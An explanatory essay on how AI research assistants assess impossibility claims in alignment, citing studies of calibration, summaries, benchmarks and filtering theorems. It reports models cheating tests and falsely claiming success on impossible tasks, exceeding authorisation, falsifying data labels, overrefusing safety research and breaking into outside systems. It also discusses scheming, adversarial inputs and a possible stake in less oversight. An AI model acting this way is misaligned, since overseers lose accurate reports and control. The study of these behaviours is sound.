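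The human agreement figure also depends on which judgments are counted. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that researchers held strongly after talking through their disagreements in pairs, and to 77 per cent when the pairs also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Discussion could correct some early disagreements, such as those caused by a researcher misreading a proposal. But the selection also removed many close calls, where experts disagree and a researcher might most want a second opinion. The 77 per cent therefore describes how well people agree on fairly clear cases. It doesn't measure how often they are right, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded.

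### Do models know how likely they are to succeed?

A model's judgement is more useful if its stated confidence is a reliable guide to whether it is right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. In August, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving, and gave a probability of success for each. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, using web search, computing tools and other instances of itself as reviewers.

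Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that somebody had settled before the forecasts and five with faulty or unclear wording. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine, or 10.3 per cent.

| Model's forecast | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
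| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were less accurate than saying 50 per cent every time, as measured by average squared error. But they helped to rank the problems. A randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71 per cent of the time. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75 per cent included four of the nine successes, so a researcher with limited computing time would have done well to start with those 17.

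The model often went wrong by mistaking a plausible reduction for a proof. It gave one conjecture a 90 per cent chance and reduced it to a set of inequalities, but could not prove them. In two of the excluded cases, it answered the question as written by exploiting a missing condition. One of these answers set a number to zero, which made an equation trivial. The answer was correct but did not settle the intended conjecture. An impossibility proof can likewise be correct but fail to settle the intended question if its formal definition of "safe" or "aligned" leaves something out.

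The study covers one model in one area of mathematics, and the model chose the problems itself. Some of the nine solutions used closely related methods, so they are not fully independent successes. The forecasts were about whether the model would find a proof, not whether a proof it had been given was correct. Work by others settled three of the 78 conjectures that the model could not, so a model's failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

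## When do AI models overstate or understate an impossibility?

An AI model overstates an impossibility claim if it turns "no general method exists" or "nobody has found a method" into "it cannot be done". It understates the claim if it ignores a limit that applies or reports success at a task that nobody could complete. For example, a model would overstate Rice's theorem by telling a developer that nobody can prove any agent safe. It would understate the theorem by promising a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one.

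### Summaries that drop the conditions

Many researchers first encounter a theorem in a model's summary, which can omit the words that limit a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, mostly abstracts from science and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the originals, such as "the drug helps patients" in place of "the drug helped 60 per cent of patients", or a recommendation in place of a finding. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in models' summaries as in those by expert human writers.

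Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models did best, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts.

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The study also measured changes that matter for clinical trials, such as a shift from past to present tense. Theorems are already written in the present tense, and a summary distorts them when it drops phrases such as "for every program" or "in the worst case". Peters and Chin-Yee also judged summaries against the original text, so a summary that repeats an overbroad abstract counts as accurate. Großmann's paper on alignment has such an abstract, and a model that reads only the abstract will repeat the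 overstatement.

### Taking a failed search for a proof

Models can also overstate a limit by concluding from their own failure to solve a problem that it has no solution. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with matching problems, in which, for example, doctors and hospitals rank each other. One strict requirement is that no doctor and hospital not matched to each other may both find the other at least as good as their current partner. If two doctors and two hospitals are all indifferent, every matching breaks this rule, so the problem has no solution. With some other preferences a solution exists, and a fast algorithm can always determine whether there is one.

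The four models in the study often returned invalid matchings for unsolvable problems. When the prompt allowed them to answer that no solution existed, they identified more of these problems but also began to call solvable ones unsolvable. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b tended to answer "no solution" from their first attempt. Wrong "no solution" answers were hard to correct because the researchers gave feedback by pointing out a pair that broke the rule, and there was no such pair when a model had proposed no matching. In a related problem about exchanging houses, the same models proposed faulty allocations instead, and feedback helped a good deal.

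Letting the models write code did not fix this. On problems with 50 participants, their programs searched by rules of thumb, and the few that finished in time reported solvable problems as unsolvable. Failing to find a solution proves that none exists only if the search covers every possibility. A model that tries a dozen designs for a shutdown mechanism and concludes that none can work makes the same mistake.

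Models can also understate an impossibility. When they had to pick a valid matching from a short list, they chose "none of the above" too rarely when it was correct, and never when the list contained a valid option. The same model can therefore be too pessimistic when it has to construct a solution and too optimistic when somebody offers it one.

### Solving a different problem

For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a version made physically impossible by a single change. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. A gauge reading agrees with this in the sound version, but in the impossible version it shows that the end moved down by 2.84 millimetres. Models had to finish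 with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be faulty.

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the contradiction, but in 11 of them the model quietly or openly repaired the problem, solved the repaired version and reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would notice the repair, but software that read only the status would not. In five cases, the structured part of the answer left the repair out. Eight of the 12 replies were about beams like the one above, where it is natural to ignore the gauge, so the rate could be quite different for other kinds of problem.

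When a user asks for something a theorem forbids, a model may deliver something weaker as if it met the request. For example, if a user asks for a checker that accepts every safe program and no unsafe one, the model might mention Rice's theorem, write a cautious checker that rejects some safe programs, and mark the job as done. The checker could be useful, but the user would misunderstand what it guarantees.

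GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions. Skill at solving problems does not explain the differences between models well. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b instead overstated impossibility. It refused 14 of the sound problems and 10 of the impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, and so reported its own limit as a property of the problem.

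Scores from a single run are also unreliable. In four runs with the same prompts, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26, 29 and only 12 of the impossible problems. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed before the fourth run or whether its behaviour varies that much.

In a second round, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows how the results changed for the four models they retested.

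| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Sound versions solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Inviting the models to reject unsound problems worked, but three of the four then solved fewer of the sound ones. Few of these losses came from rejecting sound problems. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each wrongly rejected two, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none. Most of the other losses were wrong or missing answers. The new format did slightly more harm than good for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly every problem it should have.

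Older models show a similar pattern in mathematics. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark written by mathematicians, includes 99 questions that reviewers had rejected because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model scored on these only if it diagnosed the fault. The best, GLM-5, did so 49.5 per cent of the time, against 43.1 per cent for GPT-5 and 26.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5 was among the weaker models on the benchmark's hard valid problems, where it averaged 9.6 per cent. More reasoning raised the share of hard valid problems that gpt-oss-120b solved in at least one of three tries from 18.5 to 29.7 per cent, but brought no comparable gain on the faulty questions.

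A question with a missing assumption differs from an impossible task because someone can supply the assumption. But the tendency of models to produce an answer whatever the question applies to both, and it also appeared in BrokenArXiv, where models "proved" false theorems. One possible explanation, which Yang and Wang cite but did not test, is that scoring models only on correct answers rewards guessing more than admitting that there is no answer.

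### Claiming success at an impossible task

Coding agents can also make an impossible task look finished. Anthropic gives its models programming tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. According to the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases by default and in 12.5 per cent when instructed not to. The rate for Opus 4.6 was also 45 per cent by default, but it was still 37.5 per cent with the instruction. Every figure in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 attempts per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

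OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples in a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The rate was 7 per cent for the older GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for the older GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deception by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour.

OpenAI later tested whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Exceeding authorisation is a different fault from claiming false success, so these figures are not comparable with those above. They suggest that a model's response to an impossible task depends on its training.

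These tests deliberately give models impossible tasks, which ordinary work rarely does. On real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to about once in every 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But one of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. Alignment research may also involve more impossible tasks than most work, since nobody knows in advance which of its goals are achievable.

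### Safety research that looks right and is wrong

Some developers hope that AI agents will take over a growing share of alignment research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AISI argue that this could lead to a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

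Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much to infer about a more capable model from its predecessor's score on an honesty test. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of. Training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. One of these could be a flawed proof that a safety method provides a guarantee that a theorem rules out.

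Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

Combining studies can also lead to error, even when each study is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and agents run ten studies. A model that isn't scheming would pass all of them, and a scheming one would pass each with probability one half. If the studies are independent, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to about 0.02 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass every time, ten passes lower it only to about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher, and an eleventh study of the same kind would hardly change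 it. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

In other sciences, later experiments usually expose mistaken ideas. Physicists, for example, believed in a medium that carried light waves until experiment and theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on later correction, because a wrong assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI for colleagues, makes the related point that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something and see what happens.

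This is an argument about what could happen, and there is little evidence that agents' errors will be harder to spot than people's. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from current models, 45 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.5, but both come from cheating that testers spotted. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about experimental work because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith agrees, though, that some alignment research may be unusually hard to judge.

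A developer who knows that some AI-written papers are wrong, but not which ones, can also give all of them less weight. A great deal of research would then change opinions very little, which wastes effort but doesn't create false confidence. This works against errors scattered at random through many papers, but less well against a shared assumption that nobody has noticed, because the developer doesn't know how much to discount the papers.

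Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that the plan is impossible. They want to make agents reliable at hard-to-judge tasks, either by training them on easier tasks whose lessons carry over or by breaking a judgement into parts that people can check. They note that most schemes of the second kind, including debate, assume that the parts are easy to recombine, which is not true when the evidence is correlated. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues accounts for dependence between the parts, but it may require a very large amount of computation.

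### What each error costs

Understating a limit leads a developer to release a system, or give it more access, based on a guarantee that doesn't exist. If the system is capable enough, the harm could be irreversible.

Overstating a limit leads people to stop work that would have succeeded. Someone who thought Rice's theorem ruled out verifying software would not have set Claude to work on proofs about open-source libraries. This loss is easy to overlook because an abandoned project leaves no record of what it would have found, whereas an accident may eventually expose a false assurance. However, someone else can usually pick up an abandoned idea later.

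That asymmetry is a reason to worry more about false assurance, at least where the stakes are high. If false assurance would do 20 times as much damage as abandoning a project, a developer should respect a limit even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of applying. But the developer can't weigh these harms if a model, as a precaution, reports the limit as certain instead of giving the 5 per cent chance.

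Overstating an impossibility can also make people less cautious. Someone convinced that alignment is impossible may support a halt to AI development, or may decide that safeguards are pointless and skip them. Skipping them leaves a system as poorly protected as false assurance would.

### Does a model have a stake in the answer?

These studies tested models on medical abstracts, matching problems, beams, mathematics and code, but not on claims that some part of alignment is impossible. Alignment claims might differ because a model asked whether people can control advanced AI is judging a claim about systems like itself.

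A model's verdict might be slanted for two reasons, both hypothetical. If training had given the model some preference for keeping its goals or continuing to run, that preference might affect its verdict, though the direction is hard to predict. A model that preferred less oversight could exaggerate the theorems about corrigibility to make oversight look futile, or play down the limits of testing to make its own clean record look conclusive. A model without any such preference could also be slanted because its training text favoured one side of the debate.

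The nearest evidence comes from how models behave when helping with safety research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88 per cent of simulated safety research tasks and Opus 4.7 refused 33 per cent. Such refusals mean lost research whatever the reason, but they are poor evidence of self-interest because a model may refuse a legitimate request that looks like misuse. OpenAI reports that AISI found no sabotage of safety research by GPT-6 Astra and very few refusals.

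Apollo Research came closer to the question with a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Self-interest might explain Sol's behaviour, but Sol also broke rules on tasks unrelated to its own welfare. Astra often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo does not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

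A direct test would be to give a model two versions of the same flawed argument, one about controlling AI systems and one about a neutral topic such as databases, and compare how often it finds the flaw in each.

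## How should an AI research assistant weigh an impossibility claim?

A researcher who brings an impossibility claim to an AI assistant usually has a decision to make, such as whether to drop a project or redesign it. A fixed sequence of steps makes it harder for the assistant to skip the point at which a particular claim breaks down:

1. Restate the claim with its quantifiers: every system or some systems, always or usually, certainty or high probability.
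2. Check the proof, in a proof assistant where possible, and confirm that the formal statement matches the prose.
3. Search for a counterexample.
4. List the assumptions and test each one against the system in question.
5. Find the smallest weakening of the requirement that escapes the theorem, and ask whether it would be good enough.
6. Look for published replies, and for working systems that the claim would forbid.
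7. Report each finding with its own confidence.

Some of these steps rest on evidence about how models go wrong, and others on argument alone.

| Step | Reason for it | Evidence or argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | Models' summaries often drop the conditions on a result | Evidence of the problem, but only argument that restating helps |
| Check the proof | Models miss errors in long papers, and find more when they check block by block | Evidence |
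| Seek a counterexample | One is enough to refute a universal claim | Logic, plus models' record of finding them |
| Test the assumptions | A theorem implies nothing about systems that break its assumptions | Logic |
| Relax the requirement | Databases and other useful systems get by with slightly less than the ideal | Argument from examples |
| Look for replies and working systems | A critic may have found a fault, and whatever already works is possible | Argument from examples |
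| Separate the confidences | Different doubts call for different follow-up | Argument, plus evidence that models' own figures can be far too high |

### Checking the claim

A recent theorem about language models illustrates these steps. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ask whether developers can reduce the probability of harmful replies to zero. Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Post-training, which includes RLHF, changes these probabilities. Dutt and colleagues call post-training support-preserving if every reply that had a nonzero probability beforehand still has one afterwards.

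Their first theorem covers post-training that never multiplies the probability of a harmful reply by zero. After such training, the model can still give a harmful reply to every input for which the original model could, where "can" means only that the probability is above zero. An assistant that shortened this to "post-training cannot remove harmful behaviour" would omit the condition on training and suggest that the behaviour stays common.

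The proof is short. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the original probability of reply $y$ to input $x$, let $g(y)$ be the positive factor by which post-training changes it, and let $H$ be the set of harmful replies. Afterwards, the probability of a harmful reply is

$$Q(H\mid x)=\sum_{y\in H} g(y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

No term is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. This argument is valid and easy to verify in Lean, but its conclusion adds little to its assumption. If harmful replies start at one in a hundred and training makes them ten billion times rarer, their probability is $10^{-12}$, which more training of the same kind can reduce but never bring to zero.

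The paper also has a proposition about safety filters, but it is false. These filters may query the model up to $q$ times per input before replying. The proposition is that none of them can reduce the rate of harmful output below some positive bound that depends on $q$. A filter that ignores the model and always returns the same polite refusal is a counterexample, since it never outputs anything harmful. In prose, Dutt and colleagues write only that filtering "may fail" to reach zero. Papers more often overstate their theorems in prose, but here the formal claim is stronger than the prose.

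An assistant should try to repair a false statement before discarding it. Suppose the filter must return one of the $q$ replies it has sampled. If each is independently harmful with probability $p$, then all of them are harmful with probability $p^q$, and in that case even a perfect filter must return a harmful one. This requirement makes the proposition true, but the minimum rate of harm falls quickly as $q$ grows. With $p=0.1$, it is 1 per cent for two samples and one in ten billion for ten. The repaired version therefore gives no reason to expect harm to level off as filters take more samples, and it does not apply if the filter can refuse.

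The counterexample does not refute another theorem in the paper, because that theorem is about how far a filter's output is from that of an ideal filter, which removes every harmful reply and leaves the rest alone. A filter that always refuses is also far from this ideal. The theorem is a conditional hardness result that assumes some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Dutt and colleagues only sketch the proof.

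The experiments by Dutt and colleagues do not test the first theorem. With the simplest filter, the largest of three models gave harmful replies to 24 per cent of adversarial prompts when the filter took one sample, 12 per cent with 16 samples and 9 per cent with 64. Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a plateau, although going from 16 to 64 samples still cut the rate by a quarter. The 9 per cent rate shows that a keyword filter misses many harmful replies, but it would be the same whether training had left the rarest harmful replies at $10^{-12}$ or removed them entirely. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that keyword rules also decided which replies counted as harmful, and that their results do not show alignment to be impossible.

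### From possible to frequent

The first theorem's assumption fits a bare language model well, because the model's last step converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never gives exactly zero in exact arithmetic. Many deployed systems, however, discard the least likely next tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing one, and Dutt and colleagues exclude methods that cut probabilities to zero. But discarding unlikely tokens does not reliably avoid the theorem's conclusion, because a very unlikely reply can consist entirely of likely tokens. For example, a reply of 40 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-12}$.

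The obvious weaker requirement is that harmful replies be rare instead of impossible. If each reply has a $10^{-12}$ probability of being harmful and the system sends a billion replies a day, the developer should expect about one harmful reply every 1,000 days, which would be good enough for most kinds of harm.

This calculation assumes that the probability is the same for every input. If some inputs raise it a billionfold, the model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 of them. If one input in a million is of this kind, these inputs produce about one harmful reply a day. The theorem's importance therefore depends entirely on the inputs.

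Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied how much inputs can change. They treat a model as a mixture,

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before the model receives any input. They proved that if the two parts are distinct enough, some input makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$, however small $\alpha$ is. The length of input that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the length and does not multiply it by a thousand. Their rough estimates of $\alpha$ for Llama models ranged from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-13}$, so very small probabilities may protect poorly against someone who chooses the input.

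This theorem needs a stronger assumption than Dutt and colleagues' theorem does, because it requires that the model split into the two parts. Nobody can simply extract these parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. They conclude that an input can reverse "any realistic alignment process" on a model with fixed weights, but they leave out the condition that the model splits. They also note that a limit on input length could in theory act as a guardrail, and they recommend methods that control a model while it runs, which their theorem does not cover. Discarding unlikely tokens does not prevent the bad behaviour, because the right input makes that behaviour likely.

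A search for working systems finds ways to make a probability exactly zero where a developer needs that. A judge of the kind Melo and colleagues describe gives every reply it rejects a probability of zero. A developer can also rule out an action by withholding the means to carry it out. For example, an agent without credentials for a database cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces. Neither method contradicts the theorem, because both work outside post-training.

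Replies can take years to appear. Skalse and colleagues published their theorem on finite sets of policies in 2022, and the correction came in 2026. An assistant that relied only on the original paper would repeat the faulty version.

### Reporting separate judgements

Suppose a developer asks whether the theorem by Wolf and colleagues is a decisive reason to stop relying on post-training alone for a particular chatbot. The assistant could report three judgements, each conditional on the ones above it, because a single answer wouldn't show which parts are in doubt. The numbers are illustrative.

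| Judgement | Probability | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | 0.95 | A machine-checked proof |
| The assumptions fit this chatbot, given a valid proof | 0.6 | Evidence on whether its bad behaviour separates from the rest |
| The result is practically decisive, given both | 0.3 | Tests of whether such inputs get past its other safeguards |
| All three hold | 0.17 | |

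The last figure is the product, $0.95\times0.6\times0.3\approx0.17$. Multiplying is correct only because each probability takes the earlier judgements as given.

The same 0.17 could come from a proof that is valid with probability 0.2, assumptions that fit with probability 0.95 and a result that is decisive with probability 0.9. A developer in that position should have someone check the proof. In the table's example, confirming the proof with certainty would raise the total only to 0.18, whereas tests showing that the inputs get past the other safeguards would raise it to 0.57. If the tests showed that the other safeguards stop the inputs, the total would fall to about zero.

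The remaining 83 per cent covers every case in which this theorem fails to provide a decisive reason. It is not the probability that the chatbot is safe, because the theorem's conclusion could be true even if its proof is invalid, and the chatbot could be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

How much weight the figures deserve depends on the assistant's record of past forecasts. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested settled only about a sixth as many conjectures as it had forecast. A researcher who keeps such a record can correct for an error like that. Without one, the figures mainly help to identify the weakest judgement.

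### When something searches for the worst case

Relaxing a requirement can leave serious risks in place. The claim that harmful replies are rare describes typical inputs, so it may not hold against an attacker who looks for unusual ones. Training against a flawed proxy creates a similar problem without an attacker, because it moves the policy towards behaviour that the proxy scores wrongly. A low average rate is even less reassuring if the model chooses when to misbehave, because it may do so only when the stakes are high.

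The objection holds for averages, but it does not rule out every relaxation. An assistant can ask for safety against every input that an attacker could find and use with limited time, access and attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a monitor closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but an attacker with a hundred accounts still has a 63 per cent chance. This relaxation therefore works only if the limit on attempts holds, so someone has to test that limit against people trying to evade it.

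If a single failure would be irreversible, even a small chance of it may be too high. It is then better to remove the AI's permission to act or limit the damage it could do than to argue about failure rates. This approach depends on the barrier actually existing. For example, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations because someone had misconfigured the network.

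### Second opinions and human experts

A researcher who doubts an assistant's verdict on a proof may ask another copy of the assistant, but copies tend to share errors. Suppose half of the proofs the researcher receives are valid, and the assistant accepts 90 per cent of valid proofs and 30 per cent of invalid ones. After one acceptance, the probability that a proof is valid is 75 per cent. Three acceptances would raise it to 96 per cent if the reviewers' errors were independent, but would leave it at 75 per cent if the reviewers were copies that always made the same mistakes. With real copies, the probability would be somewhere in between.

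If thousands of researchers ask the same model about the same impossibility theorem, one misreading could turn many of them away from a promising method. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company warns that errors can compound or repeat across conversations and become hard to correct.

Shared errors are a risk mainly when judging whether the assumptions fit and whether a relaxation would be good enough. A model from a different developer helps somewhat with those judgments, and a person with different training probably helps more. Shared errors matter less for a counterexample that anyone can check, which is good evidence whichever model found it, or for a proof that Lean accepts, provided that the formal statement is the right one.

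An assistant should defer to people on facts it cannot observe, such as which safeguards are running and who is likely to attack the system. It should also let them choose the acceptable failure rate, since that is a decision about who bears the risk. When a proof depends on the unwritten conventions of a specialised field, or when the assistant's own checks give conflicting results, it should say so and suggest the kind of specialist who could settle the matter.

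An AI research assistant should not defer to experts on results that anyone can verify. The specialists who believed the 3SUM conjecture, for example, were wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason, and to match its confidence to the evidence even when official scientific bodies disagree. But when nobody can check an informal argument mechanically, disagreement with most specialists is a sign that the assistant may have missed something.

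Anthropic also distinguishes between discussing a surprising conclusion and acting on it, because a series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. An assistant that becomes convinced a safety test is futile should tell the researchers why and keep running the test until they decide whether to stop it.

### Is every limit a design specification?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) takes a constructive view of impossibility results: "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." The thesis turns sixteen limits into specifications, each with a boundary that designers can compute, a measured penalty for crossing it and a rule for building within it. For example, Guo argues that a system that retrieves documents in several stages needs at least as many independent quality measures as stages, because no single score can show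 which stage failed. In the main example, a model's depth and width determine how many reasoning steps it can take before its accuracy collapses, so a designer can work out in advance when to hand a calculation to a tool.

Several alignment results fit this pattern. The theorem by Dutt and colleagues implies that a developer who needs an output to have exactly zero probability must block it, not just discourage it. Pérez-Acle's results favour rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something over rules of the form "never do X". Laidlaw and colleagues give a formula for how far a policy can move from ordinary behaviour before optimizing a correlated proxy no longer guarantees an improvement.

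Other results show that a design must change but not how. Arrow's theorem leaves a designer to choose which of five requirements to weaken, and that choice depends on what the group values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system needs assumptions about people to infer what they want. Behaviour alone cannot show which assumptions are right, so "add the right assumptions" is good advice but does not specify what to add.

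The boundary between safe and unsafe programs may also be impossible to compute. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can sort all programs into these two groups. Designers can still restrict themselves to programs they know how to check, but the theorem does not show which restriction keeps the most useful ones.

A rule based on a conditional hardness result can suddenly lose its justification, as rules based on the 3SUM conjecture would have in October 2026. Someone building a whole system also needs all the rules to hold together, and separate rules may not combine. Guo sorts the specifications into four areas, which gives six pairs. For one pair, Guo proves a result that combines specifications from both areas. Work on another pair ran into an obstruction, and the other four pairs are open.

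Treating a limit as a specification is therefore useful in the fifth step of the assessment, when the assistant looks for a way around the theorem. But not every impossibility result works as a specification, and a designer who follows a rule derived from a theorem that does not apply can give up performance for no benefit.

### Honest answers to people who want a verdict

Developers publish guidance on how confident their models should sound. Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

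How sure a model should be before it answers without hedging depends on how much better or worse each outcome is, not just on their ranking. If a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2, then a confident answer has the best expected score only when the model is at least 83 per cent likely to be right, and staying silent is best below 42 per cent. If a confident wrong answer scores −10 instead, the threshold for confidence rises to 97 per cent. This agrees with OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high. An assistant could say without hedging that the first theorem by Dutt and colleagues is valid, and still hedge about whether it matters for a given product.

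By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in everyday language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. That suits casual questions, but "probably" can mean 55 per cent to one reader and 90 per cent to another. A researcher who wants separate numerical judgements, like those in the table of probabilities, should therefore ask for them, and a company that builds a research tool can request them in its standing instructions.

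An AI research assistant should give the same assessment of a theorem to a campaigner who hopes it proves alignment impossible and to a developer who hopes it has no bearing on their product. OpenAI says that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. In a separate rule on fairness, it tells models to ignore irrelevant details, so two students with different names who submit the same proof should get the same score.

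An assistant could tell the campaigner, "The theorem shows that this kind of training never makes a harmful reply strictly impossible, but it doesn't show that harmful replies will be common or that no other safeguard can block them." The developer needs the same explanation, plus a warning that some inputs may make harmful replies much more likely.

Quoting only the first sentence to the campaigner would be accurate but misleading. Anthropic's honesty standard rules out creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also rules out being vague to avoid an argument, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". If the proof is valid, or the applicability premise is false, the assistant should say so even when the user will dislike it.

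If the campaigner instead asks for the strongest case that alignment is impossible, both companies allow the model to write it. Anthropic does not count this as lying, because the model and the campaigner both know that the essay does not express the model's own view. The model may add a note that the essay is one-sided. If the campaigner then asks whether the essay is right, the model should again give its honest assessment.

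Models do not always follow the guidance their developers publish. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with OpenAI's guidance at 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. These figures cover many kinds of behaviour besides honesty about uncertainty, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A researcher can test an assistant directly by asking how probable the same impossibility claim is in two separate conversations, expressing hope that it is true in one and false in the other, and comparing the answers.
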